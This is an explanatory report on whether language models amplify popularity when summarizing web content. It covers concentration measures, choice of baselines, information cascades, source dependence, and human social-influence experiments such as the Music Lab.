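# Do language models amplify popularity when they summarize what the web says?

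## What it would mean for a language model to amplify popularity

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. People now ask these models things they used to ask a search engine or a well-informed friend, including what to buy and read. For example, someone might ask for the best note-taking app, and the model might name the one the web mentions most often.

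That answer may be good, since people tend to talk about software that works. But they also talk about an app because they have already heard of it, which makes the number of mentions a worse guide to quality than it seems. If the model gives millions of users the same answer, the app gains customers and reviews and is mentioned even more on the web.

*Popularity bias* means favouring an item more than its quality or relevance warrants because many people choose or mention it. *Amplification* means output that is more concentrated on already popular items than a stated baseline, such as the source text or the choices people would have made themselves. Two researchers can disagree about whether the same answers show amplification because they used different baselines.

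### How popularity reaches the answer

A model can meet popularity twice, once in training and once when it looks things up.

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a stretch of text. After each prediction, training software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the actual next word slightly more likely. An app that appears on ten thousand pages therefore affects the weights far more often than one that appears on ten. This basic procedure doesn't check whether the pages are accurate or copied from one another. The information a model can produce from its weights alone, without reading any document, is called its *parametric knowledge*.

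Most models' training text is secret, so nobody outside the company can count the mentions in it. OLMo is an exception. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in its 7.4 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. They then asked two OLMo models, pair by pair, which item was more popular. The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.795 with the counts, where 1 would mean an identical order, and 0.755 with Wikipedia page views. So its weights hold a fairly good record of how often things appear in the training text. But a model should answer from popularity when asked about popularity, and the study doesn't show whether popularity also affects its answer when it is asked which item is best.

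A language model can also encounter web pages through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software fetches documents that seem relevant to the question and places them in the model's prompt before it writes its answer. *AI search* services, such as Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, use this method to write one answer from web pages, usually with citations. According to Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, who works on Google Search, has explained that AI Overviews and AI Mode split a complex question into several searches, run these in parallel and merge the results into one answer. Popularity can enter through the ranking that decides which pages the service fetches, and again through the pages themselves. If six of the eight fetched pages name the same app, the model reads that name at least six times. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, describes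 the effect differently, as an opportunity for more types of sites to appear.

The two routes can produce different results. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three systems 250 questions about business and consumer brands. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered from their weights, while Perplexity's sonar-pro searched the web every time. In the September 2026 round, the two systems without search agreed with each other on the most-named brand more often than either agreed with Perplexity. Because only one system searched, the gap could come from something else about Perplexity.

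### Four questions that people run together

The claim that models amplify popularity can mean any of four things:

- The number of mentions affects the answer.
- The number of mentions affects the answer by more than those mentions are worth as evidence.
- The answers are more concentrated on popular items than a baseline.
- The answers change what the web later contains.

A researcher can test whether the number of mentions affects a model's answer by changing that number and holding everything else fixed. If the answer changes, the model may be responding reasonably, since a hundred people who each tried an app and liked it are better evidence than three. But the hundred are much weaker evidence if most of them were following a few early reviews. This happens in an information cascade, where people sensibly copy earlier choices instead of acting on their own information, which therefore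 doesn't reach others.

Showing that a model gives mentions *too much* weight is therefore harder, because the researcher needs some idea of what the right weight is. One approach is to build cases in which fame should carry almost no weight. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept quiz questions and their correct answers fixed but swapped in more famous wrong options, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois instead of the correct answer, Marie de' Medici. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 65.1% of questions correctly when the wrong options were drawn at random and 58.7% when all three were more famous than the correct answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, fell from 70.1% to 64.5%.

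Those drops are decent evidence that fame influences answers when it shouldn't. The paper's correlation of −0.89 between an answer's being correct and the popularity of the chosen option is not, because every wrong option in that condition is more popular than the right one, so any mistake, even a blind guess, counts as favouring popularity. Several small open models also lost no accuracy. Llama 3 8B went from 44.9% to 45.5%, perhaps because, as Abdallah and colleagues suggest, a world-famous name with no connection to the question is easy to rule out.

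Concentration is a property of many answers taken together, and it can occur without popularity bias. If one app really is the best for everybody, a model that recommends it to everybody has no popularity bias, even though its recommendations are as concentrated as possible. A model might also favor famous names on individual questions and still, over a thousand users, spread its recommendations more widely than the bestseller list those users would otherwise have followed.

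A model's answers change the web only if people act on them, for example by buying the app, citing the paper or writing about it. If the new text then reaches a later model or search index, the result is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later relies on. Such loops do not always bring popular items a wider audience. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated ordinary recommender systems and found that the top items on Amazon gained both purchases and buyers, while the top tracks on the music service Last.fm gained plays mainly from existing listeners and gained almost no new ones.

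### Merton's Matthew effect

In this report, the *Matthew effect* means the tendency of those already recognized or popular to gain further recognition faster than others of equal merit. Robert K. Merton named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given". He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who kept remarking that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton later wrote that the paper should have carried Zuckerman's name as well.

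It is hard to establish that two works are "of equal merit". Merton's best cases were papers that a famous and an unknown scientist wrote together, and discoveries that two people made independently. He explained in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that a claim of unfair credit requires the contributions to be identical or nearly so. He also saw that reputation is a useful cue for choosing what to read. A chemist in the 1960s read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and eminent authors had often earned their readers' attention with earlier work.

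Researchers who study language models usually have a set of recommendations and must decide what to compare it with, and how. They seldom have a case as clear-cut as a joint paper.

### Measuring concentration

The table uses an invented example of ten note-taking apps, A to J. The web contains 100 mentions of them, and 100 users each ask a model to recommend one. The table shows how the mentions and the recommendations are distributed across the apps, along with three other distributions that the model's answers might be compared with: the first result a search engine shows the same users, the choices of people who tried all ten apps, and the app that careful testing finds best for each user.

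| App | Web mentions | Search engine | Human choosers | Best on testing | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 55 | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 25 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| G | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| J | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Top-decile share** | 30% | 55% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
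| **HHI** | 1,698 | 3,574 | 1,270 | 3,970 | 2,840 |

The *top-decile share* is the fraction of all selections that goes to the most selected tenth of items. This example has ten apps, so the top-decile share is A's share, which is 30% of the web's mentions and 45% of the model's recommendations.

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, or HHI, comes from competition law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The web mentions score 30² + 20² + 12² + 10² + 8² + 6² + 5² + 4² + 3² + 2² = 1,698, and the model's recommendations score 45² + 25² + 10² + 7² + 5² + 3² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 2,840. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of apps with equal shares that would be just as concentrated, which is about six for the web mentions and three or four for the model's recommendations.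 Some papers use fractions instead of percentages, which makes the scores 0.1698 and 0.2840.

The top-decile share doesn't reflect how recommendations are distributed below the top. If the model spread its other 55 recommendations evenly over the remaining nine apps, that share would stay at 45% while the HHI fell to about 2,361. Neither measure depends on which app is on top. If A and J were swapped in the last column, both measures would stay the same, although the model would now recommend the most obscure app most often. To show amplification, a researcher has to show that the extra concentration falls on items that were already popular.

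Luck also produces some concentration. If 100 users each picked one of ten apps at random, the luckiest app would get about 15 users rather than 10, and the HHI would average 1,090 rather than 1,000. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, allowed for this when they asked models to choose papers to cite from a pool of 120. Under random choice, the twelve most-cited papers would still have received 15.6% of the citations, so only a higher share suggests concentration beyond chance. HHIs from pools of different sizes are also hard to compare, because an even spread gives an HHI of 1,000 over ten items but 83 over 120.

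The measures sometimes disagree, so relying on only one can hide most of a change. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a Llama 3 model on about 20 million browsing sessions from a Japanese news service. For each of 193,815 articles, the model generated the headline a reader would open next, and Ishihara compared it with the article that readers most often did open next. A version of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and approaches 1 when one item takes everything, was almost the same for the readers (0.900) and the model (0.907). But the number of different headlines fell from 101,026 to 20,689, and a single garbled headline accounted for 25,840 of the model's outputs.

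### Choosing a baseline

In the invented example, 45% of the model's recommendations go to A. That is 1.5 times A's share of web mentions, so the model amplifies A's popularity relative to its source text. *LLM Biases* (2026) applies much the same test inside a recommender model, comparing an item's share of the model's attention (the weight it places on each part of its input) with the item's share of the input. The amplification is larger, a factor of 2.25, relative to the people who tried every app. But the search engine puts A first for 55 of the 100 users, so anyone who switches from it to the model moves to a less concentrated source. And if the testing is right, A is the best app for 60 of the 100 users, so the model recommends it too rarely.

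The right baseline depends on the question. Source text suits claims about what the model does to the material it has read, although a mention in that text can be a complaint. A search engine is the natural baseline for studying what changes as people move to AI search. Claims that the model is unfair call for a comparison with true quality, which is rarely known outside invented examples. A company can also compare a new system with its old one. In a Netflix experiment described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations shifted attention away from superstar titles, mostly to moderately popular ones.

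If the baseline is human choice, the result depends heavily on which humans are compared with the models. Alemohammad and colleagues gave eight experts part of the same citation task. The experts' top-decile share was 18.9%, compared with 18.7% for random choice on that part and 24.5% to 31.9% for the models. Compared with these experts, the models appear to concentrate their choices strongly. However, one person did most of the experts' work, and consumers choosing software might well concentrate their choices far more than specialists reading abstracts do.

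Żatuchin, who has an affiliation with the vendor Rankfor.AI, compared brand recommendations with company size and reached the opposite conclusion. In all five industries, the recommendations were more even than the companies' sizes. This was true even though, for 204 of the 250 questions in the February round, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. Among ten software brands, the Gini coefficient was 0.19 for recommendations and 0.81 for size, measured mostly by revenue. Part of that gap probably arises because one answer can name five brands, while a customer's dollar goes to only one.

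## When many mentions are evidence and when they are echoes

The same number of recommendations can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many of the recommenders were copying others. Long before language models existed, philosophers and economists developed theories of both independent and copied judgments to explain the behavior of voters and shoppers.

### Why counting works

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states in modern form. The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these conditions, the group becomes more likely to choose correctly as it grows, and its chance of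 doing so approaches certainty.

Accuracy rises quickly with the number of voters. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 64.8% of the time, among 11 about 75% and among 101 about 98%, because individual mistakes increasingly cancel out as the group grows.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how much each report should change a reader's odds. If a reader starts out thinking apps A and B are equally likely to be better, the odds are 1 to 1. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time is 1.5 times as likely to recommend A if A is better as if B is (60% against 40%). Each independent recommendation of A therefore multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, and each one of B divides them by 1.5. People often use the logarithm of the odds because each report then adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

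So only the difference between the two counts matters. With six recommendations for A and four for B, A leads by two, so the odds are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. Sixty against forty is the same proportion, but A leads by twenty, so the odds are about 3,300 to 1. If the reports are independent, a language model that ignored how many there were would discard nearly all of the evidence.

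### Reviewers who never met can share a mistake

Reports may not be independent even when nobody copies anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of voters who cast secret ballots and never speak to each other, but who may still have seen the same misleading witness. They then tend to be wrong together. Similarly, ten reviewers might all test an early version of an app that the company sent them, on a day when its servers had little traffic. None of them has read the others' reviews, but if one overrates the app's speed, the rest probably do too.

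An invented example shows how this affects the jury theorem. Suppose the available evidence is fair for 80% of apps, and each reviewer judges those correctly 70% of the time. For the other 20%, the evidence is misleading, and each reviewer is right only 30% of the time. Each reviewer is then right 62% of the time overall. If the reviewers were independent, the majority of a large enough crowd would almost always be right. Because they rely on the same evidence, a very large crowd gets the 80% of apps with fair evidence right and the other 20% wrong, so adding reviewers can raise the crowd's accuracy no higher than 80%.

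Adding more conditions to the theorem doesn't easily fix it. It is often reasonable to treat the reviewers as independent *given* the evidence they share. But the theorem then holds only if each reviewer is right more often than not whatever that evidence is, even when it is misleading, and this is hardly ever true. According to the encyclopedia, larger groups do tend to be more reliable, but the claim that huge groups are infallible is untenable.

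### How a cascade starts

Dependence is much stronger when people can see what others chose. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled a queue of people who face the same decision in turn. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. The model assumes that everyone reasons correctly and that nobody wants to conform for its own sake.

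Suppose people are choosing between two apps, A and B, each equally likely to be the better one. Each person briefly tries both and forms a private impression that is right 60% of the time. The names below come from a later survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021).

Ann goes first and has only her own impression, so she follows it. Bob can work out Ann's impression from her choice. If his own impression agrees, he chooses the same app. If it doesn't, the two impressions cancel out, so he flips a coin.

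Carol sees that Ann and Bob both chose A, but her own impression favours B. She knows that Ann's impression favoured A. Bob's probably did too, though it may have favoured B and he chose A by flipping a coin. If A is better, the probability that both choose it is 0.6 × 0.6 (both impressions are right) plus 0.6 × 0.4 × ½ (Ann's is right, Bob's is wrong, and his coin lands on A), or 0.48. If B is better, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.28. Their choices therefore put the odds at 12 to 7 in favour of A. Carol's own impression divides those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which leaves 8 to 7. A still has a 53% probability of being better, so she chooses it against her own impression.

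If her impression had favoured A, she would have chosen A too. Her choice is the same either way, so Dan, who is next, learns nothing from it. He is in the same position as Carol and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. This is the information cascade, and it starts with the third person. The thousandth person learns no more about the apps from watching the others than Carol did.

If Ann and Bob choose different apps, their choices cancel out and Carol starts afresh as a new Ann. That happens 24% of the time, and the chance of still having no cascade after ten people is below 0.1%. When A is the better app, each pair of choices starts a correct cascade with probability 0.48 and a wrong one with probability 0.28. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore correct with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%. For impressions that are right with probability *p*, Bikhchandani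 and colleagues give the general result for a long queue:

P(correct cascade) = *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

A person who ignored everyone else would be right 60% of the time, so the whole queue improves on that by about three percentage points. A majority vote among three people who hadn't seen each other's choices would do better, at 64.8%. If people could see all the earlier impressions, and not just the choices, those late in the queue would almost certainly choose correctly. More accurate impressions narrow this gap, but according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, the cascade always captures less than half of the improvement that shared impressions would bring.

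When ten people in a row choose A, the probability that A is better is 63% once copying is taken into account. An outsider who doesn't realise that people copied would treat the choices as independent, calculate odds of 1.5¹⁰ to 1, and put the probability at 98%.

The outcome also depends on the chance order in which impressions arrive. Everyone ends up with A if the first four are A, A, B, B, and with B if the same four arrive as B, B, A, A.

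Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion independently. In his best-known example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. At the start, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person then receives a private signal, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine signals favour B and one favours A, but the person with the A signal goes first and chooses A. The second person's signal cancels hers, so he relies on the 51% starting estimate and also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from his choice and does the same. All 100 eat at A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed his own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would the rest.

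Banerjee called this cost to everyone further back a herd externality. Joining the herd is sensible for the person who joins, but it deprives later people of what that person knew. In his formal model, the options lie along a line, only one of them is correct, and some people get no signal. If half the people get a signal and half the signals are correct, his formula gives a one-in-three chance that nobody ever finds the correct option, however many people there are. If they couldn't see each other's choices, about a quarter would find it. Banerjee showed that a large population could do better by preventing the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice.

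### How many independent reports a set of reports is worth

In a cascade, every choice after the first few is a pure copy. Most sets of web pages probably fall between pure copying and full independence. *Source dependence* is the degree to which several reports derive from one origin and so share its errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the *effective number of sources*.

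For numerical estimates there is a simple formula. Suppose that *k* testers each measure how long an app takes to open. Their errors follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve) with the same variance, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Averaging *k* independent measurements would divide the variance of the error by *k*. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. The *k* measurements are therefore worth only this many independent ones:

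effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Ten sources with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent sources. Adding ninety more raises this effective number to only about 3.3, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Number of reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1 |

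The correlation ρ is between the testers' *errors*. Two careful testers will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they depend on each other. This makes ρ hard to estimate from a set of web pages, and the answer is sensitive to its value. A single ρ is also a crude description of the web. If eight pages repeat one press release and two come from people who tested the app separately, there are three independent reports, and a reader learns more by finding that out than by guessing an average correlation.

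Many reports give simple verdicts, such as whether app A is better than app B, rather than measurements, and these need a slightly different calculation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out exact answers for such cases to test language models on them. In their set-up, an original source is right with some probability, and each report passes on the source's verdict but may accidentally reverse it, also with some probability. They kept the reliability of a single report at 0.65 and varied the dependence between reports, which they measured as the correlation between one report being correct and another being correct.

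Take three reports from one source that all say A is better, when A and B were equally likely to begin with:

| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 0.65 |

The first row is the earlier rule at work. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and three of them give odds of about 6.4 to 1. In the last row the second and third reports are word-for-word copies and change nothing. (At a dependence of 0.3 the formula for measurements would give 1.9 reports instead of 1.7, because it assumes normally distributed errors, and a verdict is simply right or wrong.)

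The second row helps explain why extra reports lose their value so fast. A dependence of 0.3 corresponds to an original source that is right about 75% of the time and reports that each reverse its verdict about 20% of the time. One report could easily be garbled. Three matching reports make it nearly certain what the original source said, but they can't show whether it was correct. Those three reports bring the probability that the verdict is correct to 0.74, and a million more would raise it only to about 0.75.

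### What breaks a cascade

A cascade rests on very little evidence, even though everyone in it makes the same choice, so a small amount of new information can end it. Suppose that a thousand people have followed Ann and Bob in choosing A. A laboratory then publishes a test that favours B, and everyone knows that such tests are right only 55% of the time, which makes the result weaker evidence than any individual's own impression. The odds on A fall from 12 to 7 to about 1.4 to 1. If the next person's own impression favours B, she will now choose B. Choices then depend on private impressions again, so information starts to build up. The thousand choices made after Ann's and Bob's don't protect the cascade, because they added no information.

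Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much regular public information would help. If each person's impression is right 75% of the time, a queue of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. The probability rises to 0.86 if, on average, one extra signal becomes public along the way, and to 0.98 if ten do.

Public information can do harm if it comes too early, though. Suppose Ann's impression is right 61% of the time instead of 60%, and everybody knows it. If Bob's impression conflicts with hers, he now copies her instead of flipping a coin, since hers is slightly more reliable. Everyone else copies her too, so the whole queue is right 61% of the time, down from 63%. A famous reviewer who publishes first can have this effect. Some courts have long guarded against it by having members vote in reverse order of seniority. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* mentions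 the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, and present-day U.S. Navy courts.

Sharing reasons is a better remedy if people share all of them. When everyone can see all earlier impressions, including those people didn't act on, the crowd eventually settles on the better app. But people usually pass on only part of what they know. If each person learns the private impression of only the person before them, wrong cascades still form and can last forever.

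Even when people can see how earlier choices turned out, they don't always find the best option. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a case in which the first person to choose an option reveals to everyone exactly how good it is. Option *a* is worth either 1 or −1, and option *b* either 2 or −2. If early signals favour *a* and it turns out to be worth 1, people may stay with it forever and never discover that *b* is worth 2, even though everything they report about *a* is true. An app with thousands of honest, favourable reviews can likewise keep its lead over a better app that almost nobody has tried.

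A cascade can also end when somebody with much stronger private information arrives. The survey gives the example of two tourists, who know little, and one local, who knows for certain which of two restaurants is good. An observer who knows nothing about the food sees two of them in one restaurant and one in the other. The observer knows that exactly one of the three is a local, but not which. If the local had gone first, the tourists would have followed and all three would be together. The person sitting alone is therefore probably the local, so the observer should eat there rather than in the restaurant with more people.

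How often such well-informed people turn up matters for the theory. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved that people in the queue eventually learn the truth if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, but may never learn it if the strength has a limit. Even when people do eventually learn, it can take so long that in practice nobody could distinguish the delay from a permanent mistake.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a cascade formed and broke in a New Mexico village, where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old one. None used it in 1945, and 60% did in 1947. In 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The reversal fits the theory, but it fits ordinary trial and error equally well, since people who grow and eat a new corn can find out for themselves whether they like it.

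### Where the model fits web text badly

The web is less prone to cascades than the model suggests, because writers can say that an app is slightly better, or that it lost their files on Tuesday, while people in the queue can communicate only by choosing A or B. Banerjee pointed out that herds don't form when each choice fully reveals the information behind it, as when everyone in turn announces a best estimate of some number. But finer choices don't always help. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* reports that when private signals are right only 51% of the time, increasing the number of options from 3 to 49 makes no difference, because everyone copies a noncommittal answer in the middle. A page also loses much of the detail when it reduces its findings to a list of the ten best apps.

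The web is worse than the model in another way. Carol sees people reject B as well as choose A, but someone reading about an app mostly sees text by people who adopted it, not by those who considered it and moved on. If people can see only how many others adopted something, and have no idea how many considered it, a cascade of rejection can't start. In a large enough population, a cascade of adoption is then certain, whether the thing is good or bad. People can avoid this if they have some idea how late they are in the queue, since few adopters after a long time is a bad sign. The date on a web page gives a reader a little of this information.

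Another assumption of the model is that one person's choice doesn't affect how good the option is for others. That is reasonable for a restaurant with plenty of tables. But a note-taking app may be more useful when colleagues also have it, and a widely used app may have more guides and add-ons. Popularity then makes the app better, so following the crowd is reasonable even if the crowd first chose it for poor reasons.

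People in the model also know that others copy, and they allow for it. Real people often treat reports that share an origin as if they were independent, a habit called *correlation neglect*. In models that include this habit, people grow more confident with each copied choice, and a mistaken belief that a little public information could otherwise have overturned becomes very hard to change.

Finally, people sometimes write things for reasons unrelated to what they know. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from this observation and draws on the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging something more likely when examples come easily to mind. In an *availability cascade*, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Some repeat it because they take other people's apparent belief as evidence, as Carol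 did. Others doubt it but repeat it anyway, or keep quiet, because they want approval. The public record then shows more agreement than there is in people's actual opinions.

The number of mentions can also reflect what the media find interesting. Kuran and Sunstein contrast the heavy American coverage of industrial waste dumps with the scant attention given to deer, whose 500,000 collisions with cars killed 100 people in 1996. Activists and companies may also try to start a cascade, and they don't need many supporters to do it. Kuran and Sunstein cite psychological experiments showing that one person's repetition of a claim can substitute for another person's endorsement. If a firm puts the same boast on fifty websites, a reader who counts pages will mistake one report for fifty.

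Kuran and Sunstein's main cases, including the alarm over toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, are scares they considered exaggerated. These cases make the mechanism believable but can't show how often it produces false beliefs, particularly since Kuran and Sunstein also credit such campaigns with drawing attention to real problems.

Unlike Carol, who has to choose third, a language model can read the whole queue at once, including any dates, explanations and links on the pages. It then has to judge how many independent reports lie behind the mentions. It can use frequency as evidence, as long as it accounts for dependence among the mentions. But it can also discount repeated mentions too heavily. If three people tested an app separately, each with a reliability of 0.65, counting them as one because they all appear on the same website would give a probability of 0.65 instead of the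 correct 0.865.

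## Experiments on how people respond to popularity

Knowing how much weight people give popularity helps us judge whether a language model gives it too much. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have measured this by showing some people what others chose or claimed, then comparing their responses with those of people who saw something different or nothing.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested cascade theory with a guessing game. One urn held twice as many light balls as dark ones, and the other held twice as many dark as light. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six students then took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing a guess about which urn it came from. Each student heard all the earlier guesses but saw only their own ball, and earned money for guessing correctly.

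A third student who hears two guesses for the light urn should copy them even after drawing a dark ball, like Carol with the apps. In 56 rounds of the basic game, the guesses became lopsided enough for a cascade to be possible, and one formed in 41 of those rounds.

In longer queues, people still often trusted their own ball over the earlier guesses. Goeree and colleagues (2007) ran a similar game with 20 or 40 people. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed their data and found that when about 90% of earlier guesses favoured the wrong urn, 77% of the next guesses did. When 64% favoured it, 57% of the next guesses did. People who trusted their own ball gave later players new information, which the theory says shouldn't happen in a cascade. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that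 the average player went against their own ball only when the odds that it was misleading were above 2 to 1. To maximise their winnings, players should have done so at any odds above 1 to 1, so by that standard people in these games copy too little.

### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied choices about music, which, unlike those in urn games, have no right answer. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could play 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero,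 and nobody could see another world's counts.

The eight worlds are eight runs of the same process, so if a song does much better in one than in another, the song itself can't be the reason. The independent group's choices measure quality in the limited sense of how much a song appeals to this audience when nobody can see what others chose.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. The first version showed the songs in a grid, in random order, with the counts beside them. The second listed them from most to least downloaded, which made popularity much harder to miss. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give figures for both:

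| | Random grid | Sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In the sorted-list experiment, the independent group's Gini coefficient was only 0.19. In both experiments, every world with visible counts was more unequal than the independent group.

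Success also became less predictable. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. In both experiments, it was larger than the difference between two random halves of the independent group. It was also about 50% larger with the sorted list than with the grid, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (p ≈ 0.06). Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th out of 48 songs in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

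Quality still had some effect. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for those in between.

Popularity seems to have affected downloads largely by influencing which songs people played. In the sorted-list experiment, visitors who saw the counts played only 3.5 songs on average. They downloaded 40.1% of the songs they played, not much more than the independent group's 37.7%. A repeat with 2,930 older and more international participants supports this. Those who saw the counts played an average of 7.2 songs, and the results differed less between worlds, although inequality was about as high as before. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to be missed because people listened to so many more songs.

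The Music Lab had no advertising, reviews by critics or conversations between friends, so Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets. But the songs were free and unfamiliar, and someone paying for software might look at it more carefully before following the crowd.

### One unearned vote

The Music Lab let popularity build up naturally, but Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, gave some comments on a real news-sharing site a single fake vote. The experiment included 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave 4,049 an up-vote as soon as they appeared, gave 1,942 a down-vote and left the rest alone. The site didn't sort comments by score, so the vote couldn't move a comment to a better position.

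The first person to view a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. The final scores of comments with fake up-votes were 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but also extra up-votes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two cancelled out. Taylor (2013) added in his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the fake votes drew more people into voting but didn't seem to attract a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect therefore came from people changing their opinions.

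Even on this one site, the effect varied by topic. *Views you can use?* (Dizikes, 2013) reports that up-votes snowballed for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT, fun or general news.

The asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes may not be universal either. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit, one of which covered 93,019 posts, according to *Your (social media) votes matter* (Sieff, 2017). They reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) that a random up-vote raised posts' final scores by 11% but had no clear effect on comments. A random down-vote lowered posts' scores by 5% and comments' scores by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had found. Reddit uses votes to rank comments, so an early down-vote can hide a comment from people who might have offset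 the down-vote.

The voters may have been rational, since they couldn't know that the vote was fake. But the experiments show that a tiny accident can have lasting consequences.

### Whether a false lead lasts

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up to the Music Lab with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let songs accumulate downloads and then reversed the chart. The most popular song moved to the bottom and was shown with the lowest download count, the second most popular moved to second from the bottom with the second-lowest count, and so on through the list. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best ones recovered.

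Van de Rijt reanalysed the same data and reached a more optimistic conclusion. He looked at the 20 pairs of songs in which swapping places had favoured the worse song. In every pair, the worse song's advantage shrank as more people took part. Even the best song, which had restarted at the bottom of a long list, got more downloads than its falsely promoted rival from the second half of participants in both worlds, though in one the margin was only 75 to 74.

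He explains that a false lead lasts only if newcomers favour the leader at least as strongly as earlier people did. Suppose 95% of people have chosen app A, but only 55% of newcomers do, because many of them can tell that B is better. A's share falls, so the next newcomers see a smaller majority and are less swayed by it. The table shows how far the response fell short of the signal in several of the experiments he reanalysed.

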